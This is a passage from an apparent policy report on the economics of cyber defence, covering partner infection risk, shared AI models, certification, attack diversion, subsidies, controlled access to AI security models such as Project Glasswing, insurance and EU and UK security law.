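| Firm invests | £170,000 | £470,000 |
| Firm does not invest | £200,000 | £440,000 |

If neither firm invests, each has a 20% chance of a direct breach. In the other 80% of cases it still has a 30% chance of infection, which adds 24 percentage points. The total risk is 44%, which gives an expected loss of £440,000. A firm that invests alone pays £170,000 and still faces the 30% chance of infection, so its expected cost is £470,000.

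A firm saves £30,000 by matching its partner's choice, whether or not the partner invests, so both matching outcomes are stable. Two firms that start without defence can stay that way indefinitely, although each would be £270,000 a year better off if both invested.

Infection makes defence less valuable because it spoils some of the benefit. Defence removes a 20% chance of losing £1 million, which is worth £200,000 to a firm with a safe partner. With an undefended partner, the firm would have lost the £1 million anyway in 30% of those cases, so defence is worth only £140,000. Three outcomes are possible, depending on the price:

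- Below £140,000, each firm invests whatever the other does.
- Between £140,000 and £200,000, each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above £200,000, neither firm invests. Up to £440,000, both would still be better off if both did.

At prices between £140,000 and £200,000, neither firm has any reason to back out once it is sure that the other will invest. At £250,000, an agreement would be much harder to keep, because each firm could save £50,000 by quietly dropping its defence while the other kept paying.

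The problem grows with the number of undefended partners. The most that a firm should pay for defence is £200,000 multiplied by 0.7 once for each undefended partner. That comes to £98,000 with two partners, about £34,000 with five and less than £6,000 with ten, and it approaches zero as the number rises. The problem is worse for computer networks than for the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model. One infected computer can infect all the others, but a bomb can explode only once, so each airline runs less risk from any particular bag when there are more airlines.

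The size of the trap depends on how easily a breach spreads. The 30% chance of infection is higher than the partner's own 20% chance of a costly breach, which makes sense only if intruders sometimes pass through a partner without doing it much damage. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a computer must catch a virus before it can pass it on, which would limit the chance of infection to 20%. At 20%, a firm with an undefended partner should pay up to £160,000 for defence, so at a price of £170,000 the two firms can still get stuck without it. If only half of the partner's breaches spread, the firm should pay up to £180,000, so both firms invest.

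The model also assumes that defence works only against direct attacks. That is roughly true of a firewall or an email filter, but strong defence also monitors the network for odd behaviour, wherever the intruder came from. If the £170,000 package stopped just over a tenth of the infections that arrive through the partner, a firm that invested alone would pay less than £440,000 and both firms would invest. A firm can also limit what its partners' systems can reach. Infection therefore better explains why firms neglect measures that only block direct attacks than why they reject AI-based monitoring.

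Kunreuther and Heal do not test their model on data. The model predicts that firms spend less on defence when they expect their partners to be careless. Attackers can reach firms through their suppliers' software, and CSIS gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose product spread an attack to its customers in 2020. But such cases do not show that the victims had spent less because they expected their partners to be careless.

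### Many firms, one AI model

Firms that have no dealings with each other can share a weakness if they depend on the same AI model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies this in the financial system.

A financial system can normally absorb one bank's mistake because the other banks are sound. Suppose each of a hundred banks has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, one bank fails in a typical year and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If all hundred use AI agents built on the same model, and the only risk is a flaw in that model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together, and adding more banks does not lower it.

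Nagaraj and Lee then add an attacker who chooses where to strike. Each extra bank that relies on the shared model makes a successful attack more valuable, but the attack costs the same, so popular models are more attractive targets.

They also find that banks spend too little on prevention when breaches can spread between them, and that the shortfall is proportional to how far a breach reaches. Suppose a breach would cost a bank £10 million and each of five other banks £2 million. When the bank decides how much to spend on prevention, it ignores the £10 million of harm to the others. If the breach would reach ten other banks, the bank ignores £20 million.

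The paper assumes that a check cannot stop an irreversible action once an AI agent takes it, so only prevention works against irreversible harm, and better monitoring doesn't help. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which would be too pessimistic for a bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them.

The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. Its finding that firms underinvest is unsurprising, because any firm that ignores part of the harm will tend to spend too little on avoiding it. The size of the shortfall for real banks is unknown. The shared-model argument matters more for the choice between weak and strong defence. If thousands of firms buy strong defence that relies on the same AI model, a trick that fools the model could expose all of them at once. Each firm would be safer on most days, but together they would face a new risk that none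 of them would have considered when buying the product.

### Products that buyers cannot judge

Even a firm that would gain from strong defence may refuse to pay for it because it cannot tell good products from bad ones. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

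The same can happen to AI security products. Suppose the furniture maker has £1 million at stake and a 10% chance of a breach. A good product cuts the chance to 2%, so it is worth £80,000 a year, and it costs £55,000 to supply. A poor one cuts it to 8%, so it is worth £20,000, and it costs £10,000 to supply. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most £50,000, the average of the two values. The maker of the good product cannot cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market. The furniture maker can then no longer buy a product that would have made it £25,000 a year better off.

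Certificates can fail to solve this problem if the seller pays for them. Anderson compares government schemes for evaluating secure computer products. In the older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government carried out the tests because it was going to rely on the products. In the later European and international schemes, makers chose and paid the evaluator, which gave them a reason to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the system unsatisfactory in all of them.

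Benjamin Edelman measured a similar problem among websites. Anderson and Moore report that about 3% of the websites he studied were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large provider. Dishonest sites had more to gain from looking trustworthy, so they were more eager to get certified. This is evidence that a certificate can attract the wrong applicants, although it concerns websites and is two decades old. The Cyber Essentials holders in DSIT's survey were more worried about attacks than other organisations were, so that scheme may attract careful applicants instead.

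The lemons argument works only if sellers know how good their products are, and Anderson and Moore point out that software makers often don't know how secure their own software is. If neither buyers nor sellers know, sellers have no special reason to withdraw good products from the market, and good and bad products both sell at an average price. Makers would still have little reason to improve their products, since buyers could not see the improvement and would not pay for it.

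The evidence that buyers cannot judge AI security products is fairly good, since even researchers have not measured how much strong defence reduces losses. No study appears to have tested whether this has driven good products out of the market. Large sellers can also reassure buyers through free trials, refunds and a reputation they want to protect. However, Anderson notes that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because that is safer for their careers if something goes wrong.

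### When defence pushes attackers elsewhere

One firm's defence can help other firms or leave them unaffected, but it can also harm them by diverting attacks to them. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may break into the next one instead, and both owners may then spend too much on security.

Suppose a criminal has time to attack only one of two accounting firms in a town, and a successful attack costs the victim £100,000. Each firm can buy visible protection for £30,000, which sends the criminal to the other firm if that one is unprotected. If neither buys it, each has an even chance of being the victim and expects to lose £50,000. If only one buys it, that firm pays £30,000 and its neighbour expects to lose the full £100,000. If both buy it, the criminal chooses at random, and each firm's expected cost is £80,000. Buying protection is cheaper for each firm whatever the other does,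 so both buy it, and each is £30,000 worse off on average than if neither had.

This result assumes that protection moves attacks without stopping any. If it also stopped more than 60% of the attacks on a protected firm, the two firms would be better off buying it. Whether a market supplies too much or too little of a protective measure therefore depends on how many attacks the measure prevents and how many it moves.

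Researchers have measured how one owner's protection against car theft benefits others by studying Lojack, a small radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Owners in American cities hid it in their cars, so thieves could not tell which cars had it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, found that car theft fell sharply in city centres after Lojack arrived, by one theft a year for every three devices installed there. All car owners benefited, and the buyer received less than 10% of the benefit, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Ayres and Levitt concluded that the market would supply far too few of the devices.

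In Mexico the same device had the opposite effect on other owners. Ford installed it in certain new models in certain states and advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by about 55%, but that extra thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states offset most of that fall. The rise was largest for models that Ford sold with the device elsewhere. Thefts did not change significantly in distant states, or among unprotected cars in the states that had the device.

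These studies suggest that visible and hidden cyber defences may affect other firms differently. Criminals who search the internet for outdated remote-access devices can see which firms have replaced theirs, so replacing one may send them to another firm. They cannot see from outside whether a firm's network is monitored. If enough firms had monitoring, criminals would run a higher risk of detection overall, which would also benefit firms without it. On this reasoning, the market would tend to supply too little monitoring, which is one of the main parts of strong defence.

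The comparison with cars has limits. Police in Los Angeles used Lojack to break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars, but a hacker who sets off an alarm may be in another country and lose only a few hours' work. Nobody appears to have measured how many cyber attacks move from protected firms to unprotected ones. AI could also make diversion less important. The criminal in the example had to choose between two firms, but a criminal with cheap AI tools can attack both, so protecting one firm no longer diverts an attack to the other.

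Diversion is more plausible where some firms get strong defence well before others. For the first two months after Anthropic released Mythos, only about 50 organisations had access to it, and the later expansion to about 200 still favoured large multinational companies. CSIS expects this to shift the heaviest losses onto small firms in America and foreign ones. It says the cost of defence could then keep small firms out of industries that handle sensitive data, leaving those markets to fewer, larger companies. This forecast assumes that access to the strongest models protects firms much better than ordinary good practice does, and the NCSC's findings on recent attacks give some reason to doubt that.

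### How far insurance, contracts and reputation help

Firms already have some ways to make each other careful. The most direct is a contract in which, in the two-firm example, each firm promises to invest if the other does. Both would want to keep that promise. Large buyers can refuse to deal with suppliers that don't meet a security standard, as the British government does when a contract requires Cyber Essentials. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could do the same for a whole sector, for example by having airlines refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen them.

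Contracts work less well as supply chains grow longer. A carmaker can inspect the companies that sell it parts, but it may not know who supplies those companies. Contracts also tend to protect the stronger party. JLR could demand better security from a small supplier much more easily than the supplier could demand it from JLR, even though the 2025 cyberattack on JLR harmed its suppliers.

Insurance gives a firm more reason to reduce its own risk if the insurer charges careless customers more. It does less to reduce harm to others, because an insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them. In the two-firm example, if one firm's partner is undefended, an insurer covering only that firm could cut its premium by only £140,000 for £170,000 of defence. An insurer that covered both firms could require both to invest, which would cut expected claims by £880,000 for £340,000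 of defence.

A single attack can also hit many customers at once, which makes cyber risk expensive to insure. Anderson and Moore cite work by Ogut, Menon and Raghunathan, who found that such linked risks lead firms to buy too little security and insurance. In 2006, Anderson and Moore described the cyber insurance market as underdeveloped. It has grown since, and insurers such as At-Bay and Coalition now monitor their customers' systems for weaknesses, so this obstacle is probably smaller than it was.

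Some breaches carry a larger reputational penalty than others. Anderson and Moore report that Campbell and colleagues found a company's share price was more likely to fall after a breach if confidential information had leaked. Acquisti and colleagues also found a fall after privacy breaches, but their results were less conclusive and the price eventually recovered. This penalty is weaker still for the many defenders without a share price, such as the dental chain. If criminals use the chain's email to defraud a supplier, the supplier may never learn where the false invoice came from.

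## Can subsidies, controlled access or legal duties make strong defence the better choice?

Contracts, insurance and reputation make firms count some, but not all, of the harm their breaches do to others. Governments can go further by paying for defence or requiring it, and AI companies can decide who gets their strongest tools first. Bashir and colleagues test subsidies in a game between 100 attackers and 100 defenders.

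Bashir and colleagues first assume that a few committed defenders, such as government agencies, security vendors and regulated companies, always use strong defence whatever it costs. Ordinary defenders may copy them. The researchers then add a subsidy that covers the committed defenders' whole cost of strong defence. The table gives averages over their 10,000 random games, with *β*, which sets how strongly players respond to differences in payoff, at 1.

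| Committed defenders, out of 100 | Time with strong defence | Time with attacks | Rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 39% | 0.134 |
| Six, without a subsidy | 81% | 38% | 0.108 |
| Six, with a subsidy | 99.8% | 36% | 0.088 |
| All 100, without a subsidy | 100% | 36% | 0.091 |

With six subsidised defenders, almost everyone ends up with strong defence, and successful attacks fall by about a third. Most of this drop comes from better protection, because attackers attack almost as often as before. Roughly 34% of attacks succeed without committed defenders, compared with 24% with six subsidised ones.

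Bashir and colleagues conclude that a small, well-supported group of trusted defenders can make a whole population safer without the government paying for everyone. That would be excellent value for public money, so the next two parts check the result with calculations that use the paper's formulas but that Bashir and colleagues did not report.

### Why a few committed defenders matter so much

An ordinary firm with weak defence can always come across one of the six firms committed to strong defence, even when every other ordinary firm has weak defence. Strong defence therefore cannot die out, but weak defence can, because no firm in the model is committed to it.

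In the main example, everyone starts under attack with weak defence, and one ordinary firm tries strong defence. Strong defence then has a 0.3% chance of spreading to everyone if there are no committed defenders and an 83% chance if there are six, although its payoff is still slightly lower. With those six, strong defence would eventually spread to everyone even if firms copied each other completely at random.

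Some real firms also will not give up weak defence. In DSIT's survey, 45% of British businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If six defenders in the model never gave up weak defence, they would cancel the head start from the six strong ones.

Committed defenders also lose their influence when firms respond strongly to small differences in payoff. In the main example, this happens under attack once *β* exceeds about 10. Bashir and colleagues propose the subsidy to solve this.

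### Where the threshold of six comes from

In the main example, weak defence earns 0.0221 more than strong defence under attack. The subsidy pays each committed defender 0.41, the full cost of strong defence. The paper spreads this money over all 100 defenders when it calculates the payoff that strong defence appears to offer the others, so each subsidised defender adds 0.0041 to that payoff. Five subsidised defenders add 0.0205, which is too little to close the gap, and six add 0.0246, which is enough.

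The threshold is therefore 0.0221 ÷ 0.0041, or 5.4, which rounds up to 6. It depends on a very small gap between the two packages, 0.0221. If the benefit of staying safe and the loss from a breach are the same for both packages, as they would be for a single firm, the gap under attack grows to 0.142 and the threshold to 35. In quiet times the threshold would be 52.

Ordinary defenders would not receive the subsidy, so a firm that copied a subsidised neighbour would pay the full cost of 0.41 itself and earn less than before. A manager who did not know about the grant might still copy the neighbour, but would discover the mistake when the bill arrived. In the model, the subsidy matters most when firms respond strongly to payoffs, and such firms are the most likely to notice that their neighbour is subsidised.

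For the same money, the government could give every strong defender 0.0246, which is more than the gap and would make strong defence the better choice for each of them. Bashir and colleagues suggest that targeted payments may work better than equal ones, but their formula does not support this.

The 99.8% in the random games also looks too high. Costs in the model are always below 1, so six subsidies add less than 0.06 to the payoff of strong defence. Six unsubsidised committed defenders can already overcome a disadvantage of about 0.22, so the subsidy should raise that to 0.28 at most. The 99.8% would therefore require the disadvantage to be between about 0.22 and 0.28 in nearly all the games that weak defence was still winning. The simulation may have produced this figure by crediting every strong defender with the full subsidy.

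Bashir and colleagues also report that the subsidy makes defenders better off. With ten committed defenders, it raises the average defender's payoff from 0.274 to 0.315. This gain of 0.041 is exactly the subsidy itself, ten payments of 0.41 averaged over 100 defenders. Nobody in the model pays for the subsidy, and subtracting its cost leaves no gain. The attackers' average payoff barely changes, from −0.190 to −0.191, so the subsidy does little to change behaviour in that example. Bashir and colleagues say, though, that their subsidy is simplified and that budgets need further study.

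### Which defenders to pay

Subsidising an organisation that would buy strong defence anyway adds no protection directly. Wang, An and Chan (2019), in *Who Should Pay the Cost*, look for the payments that change the most decisions. In their model, a government with a fixed budget first hands out grants, then firms decide whether to invest while an attacker decides whom to attack. As in Kunreuther and Heal's work, defence stops direct attacks but not attacks that arrive through a partner.

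A firm invests if its grant covers the gap between the price of defence and what defence is worth to it. For each of the two linked firms in the last section, defence cost £170,000 a year and was worth £140,000 with an undefended partner and £200,000 with a defended one. A government grant of just over £30,000 makes one firm invest whatever the other does. Its partner then gains by investing without a grant, and the pair saves £540,000 a year.

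Such chain reactions appear in the simulations of Wang and colleagues. In some simulations, investment rose smoothly as the budget grew, but in others it jumped once the budget passed a certain size, so a government that spent slightly less than that would have got much less for its money.

If an attacker can hit only one firm, a simple procedure provably finds the best allocation of subsidies. It ranks firms by the total damage an attack on each would cause, including damage that spreads to others, and subsidises the top-ranked firms that would lose least themselves. Suppose a breach at a software supplier would cost the supplier £100,000 and its customers £5 million, while a breach at a bank would cost the bank £5 million. The supplier should get the grant, because the bank already has a strong reason to invest.

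This is better guidance than paying firms that are already committed, but it relies on a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that when firms could settle on either a good or a bad outcome, they settle on the one that is best for the government. Suppose defence cost each of the two linked firms £250,000. Grants of £50,000 each would be enough if each firm trusted the other to invest. If neither did, the government would have to pay one firm £110,000 to invest whatever the other did, and pay the other £50,000.

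The government also needs to know how likely a breach is to spread between each pair of firms. The method beat equal grants and grants in proportion to losses, even when these probabilities were wrong by up to 10%. But the tests covered at most 20 firms, and the two real networks were of ties within a highland tribe and among monks in a monastery. With 20 firms and six simultaneous attacks, the calculation took more than an hour. A government would have to apply the principle without the exact calculation, for example by giving priority to small suppliers that many others depend on.

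### Grants in practice

The largest American scheme of this kind is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. Congress set aside $1 billion for it over four years, and states must pass at least 80% of their share to local bodies such as towns and school districts. In a 2025 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 839 projects worth about $172 million, including new equipment, contractors and second login checks. Wang and colleagues note that Britain gave businesses grants and vouchers for cyber security in 2015 and 2016.

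No evaluation of either scheme appears to have compared breaches at organisations that got money with breaches at similar ones that didn't. Counting projects shows that organisations received money, but not that it prevented any breaches. When a scheme has more eligible applicants than it can fund, officials could choose recipients by lottery and later compare their breaches with those of the applicants who missed out.

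Grants suit the water utility, which wants strong defence but cannot pay for it. They can also persuade a firm that doesn't consider strong defence worth the price, but at a higher cost. The dental chain would need a grant of $100,000 a year. In the last section's example, its strong defence would save patients and suppliers $120,000 a year, a net gain of $20,000. If strong defence cut the chance of a breach by two percentage points instead of three, the grant would have to be $110,000 and would save others only $80,000. Nobody has measured the real reduction, so a government cannot tell whether the grant would save more than it costs.

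A subsidy can also replace money a firm would have spent anyway. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2015 model in which government incentives work well only if firms use the best mix of security measures and are willing to raise their spending. A grant for software alone would not meet the first condition at the hospital without a security engineer. A grant that pays for an engineer but ends after three years leaves the recipient with a salary it could not afford without the grant.

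### Early access for trusted defenders

Differential access means giving trusted defenders earlier, wider or cheaper access to powerful AI than others get. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, set out three versions, and recommend tighter control as a model's hacking ability grows:

- Promote access: developers open the model widely and encourage defenders to use it. This suits models that would add little to what attackers can already do.
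- Manage access: developers check who users are and control which abilities each of them can use.
- Deny by default: only a few defenders get in. The developer or a government might use the model to test other organisations' systems for them, so that they benefit without touching it.

Under managed access, companies whose products many others rely on, such as makers of operating systems, would get first priority for advanced tools, along with critical organisations that lack skills, such as many energy companies. Security researchers would come next. Small businesses would probably get nothing directly.

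Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, follows this pattern closely. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

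OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits more people but checks who they are. In spring 2026, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In May, it opened its most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

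### What the early access fixed

After about a month, roughly 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model on one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier model had found in a previous version.

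The total number of flaws the partners have fixed is unknown, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. The clearest figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. By 2 November 2026 it had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had issued fixes for 629, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

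VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, far fewer than 629, and only 15 of them since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw that a maintainer repaired after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on flaws, which may explain its sharp tone but does not make its figures wrong.

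Even the larger number is only 12% of the flaws reported. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, so maintainers are catching up slowly. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of them describe flaws that don't exist.

Those unchecked reports leave volunteers with more work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

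Paying for repairs might now do more good than searching for more flaws. If each of the 5,087 reports took an engineer eight hours at $85 an hour, the work would cost about $3.5 million, far less than the $100 million in model credits. Some companies are already working on repairs. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

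VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the findings matter little. But the project aimed to find flaws before attackers used them, so a low number would also be expected if the project were succeeding.

### Did small organisations benefit?

Small organisations gained mostly through safer shared software. A bakery that uses Firefox, for example, got Mozilla's 271 fixes free in an ordinary update. But not every program updates itself, and eWeek reports Anthropic's warning that users may not have widely installed a fix even after a program's maintainers release it.

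Organisations can also benefit from controlled-access models through their suppliers. In June 2026 OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products, with the looser limits of its trusted-access programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in its own code-scanning product and adding it to partners' products. Customers see what the model finds but cannot use the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This arrangement lowers the risk of misuse and spares customers the approval process, though each still has to buy a product and deal with its results.

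OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defenders with few resources, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Even if credits covered all of the dental chain's AI tools, it would save only $45,000 of the $150,000 that strong defence costs. Its break-even loss would fall from $4.3 million to $2.8 million, still well above the $1 million it has at stake.

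Early access therefore helps organisations that have staff and a motive but cannot get the tools. It does little for those that have decided strong defence is not worth the price. It can also end suddenly. eWeek reports that an American government directive once forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide. A defender that relied on that model would have lost it without warning. The National Academies expects controlled access to provide extra time but not to last, because AI spreads quickly around the world. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools.

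### Defence that comes with the product

Sharing one provider among many firms lowers the price of strong defence instead of helping each firm pay it. Five analysts who watch networks day and night cost about $890,000 a year. If one provider's team served 50 firms, each would pay $17,800. Suppose software and connection add $7,200 for the dental chain, so that strong defence costs it an extra $25,000 instead of $130,000. If strong defence still cuts the chance of a breach by three percentage points, it is worth buying when a breach would cost the chain more than about $833,000. The chain itself stands to lose $1 million, so it would now choose strong defence without a subsidy or a law.

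This depends on the shared team working nearly as well as a dedicated one. An analyst with 50 customers knows less about each, and may not be able to tell an intruder from an accountant working late. If the shared team cut the chance by only two percentage points, the break-even loss would be $1.25 million, and weak defence would again be cheaper.

Shared provision addresses all three reasons for weak defence, because it costs less, can make strong defence worth buying, and supplies the staff. It also suits organisations with old or unusual systems. Ee and colleagues point out that many energy companies cannot easily add AI to equipment designed decades ago, and suggest giving the tools to the specialist firms that already protect these companies.

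Default settings go further, because they protect owners who have never thought about security. Only 47% of British businesses require a second login check anywhere. Although the check is still a weak defence, a cloud email provider that turns it on by default protects every customer that doesn't turn it off. The provider pays for support calls from people who lose their phones, and customers lose a few seconds at each login.

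The main danger of relying on a shared provider is that many firms can fail together. Ee and colleagues note that in 2020, attackers who tampered with a SolarWinds update reached about 18,000 organisations. A provider can also cause widespread damage by accident, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at banks and airlines around the world. Providers therefore need stronger protection than any of their customers, and customers need a way to keep working when a provider fails.

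### Insurance conditions

An insurer can charge careless customers more, and it can also refuse to cover them unless they take certain precautions. Such a requirement affects even firms that have never worked out what a breach would cost, but not firms without insurance.

Insurers have little reason to insist on strong defence, however. Coalition's average customer had expected claims of about $1,800 in 2025, so even a free policy would save the customer less than an analyst costs for a week. For the dental chain, strong defence would cost an extra $130,000 and save an insurer at most $30,000 a year in claims. An insurer that demanded it would lose the customer to a competitor. It makes more sense for insurers to demand second login checks, tested backups and prompt updates, which cost little relative to the losses they prevent.

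Customers can also claim to have protections they haven't put in place. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use second login checks throughout but had used them only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to be honest, but cancelling a policy after a breach is too late to prevent it. Insurers that scan customers' systems from outside can catch some false answers earlier, though they cannot see most of what happens inside a network.

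### Legal duties

A law can make a firm address harm that it would otherwise leave to others. The European Union has two main laws of this kind, which apply to different parties.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital parts, from routers to accounting software. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

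This law gives the security work to makers, who can do it more cheaply than their customers. If a maker with 100,000 customers spends £1 million on building automatic updates, the cost is £10 per customer, and nobody has to persuade each customer to care about security. The law also helps buyers who cannot judge a product, because every product must meet a minimum standard. But a maker with 100 customers would have to charge each one £10,000 to cover the same cost, and might leave the European market instead. Most makers can also assess their own products, which could lead to generous assessments like those Anderson found when makers paid their evaluators.

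The NIS2 directive covers organisations that use computers to provide important services, in sectors such as energy, health, transport and water. It mostly leaves out those with fewer than 50 employees. The rest must manage their cyber risks, including those that come from suppliers, and report serious incidents. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held responsible for failures. These duties have varied by country, because many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive fully into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27.

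Britain's government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in Parliament in November 2025. The bill extended existing rules for essential services to data centres and to medium and large managed service providers, because an intruder who gets into a provider can reach all its customers. It also set maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

None of these measures requires anyone to use AI-based defence. They call for precautions in proportion to the risk, which in many cases means the basics, and that is sensible for most firms. Strong defence would cost the furniture maker with £300,000 at stake £31,000 a year more than the firm would gain from it, so forcing it to buy the package would be a waste unless a breach would also do a lot of harm to others. The basics would have helped some large organisations too. Ee and colleagues attribute the 2021 attack on Colonial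 Pipeline mainly to the lack of a second login check on remote access.

A legal duty has to be enforced before it changes the financial calculation. If the furniture maker's only reason to buy strong defence were the risk of a fine, and inspectors visited one firm in a hundred each year, the fine would have to exceed £3.1 million to make the purchase worthwhile. Paying a consultant £5,000 to write a security policy would look far more attractive. The American hospitals that adopted technology for show, and got little protection from it, may have reasoned in a similar way. Written policies are less likely to satisfy inspectors who test whether a backup restores or whether a former employee's account still works.

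Legal duties cannot supply money or staff. A fine will not help a hospital recruit an engineer, and it will leave a water utility with less to spend. Detailed rules can also delay better protection. Ee and colleagues warn that the American power grid's security standards, which require extensive documentation, could make the companies that run the grid slower to adopt AI tools.
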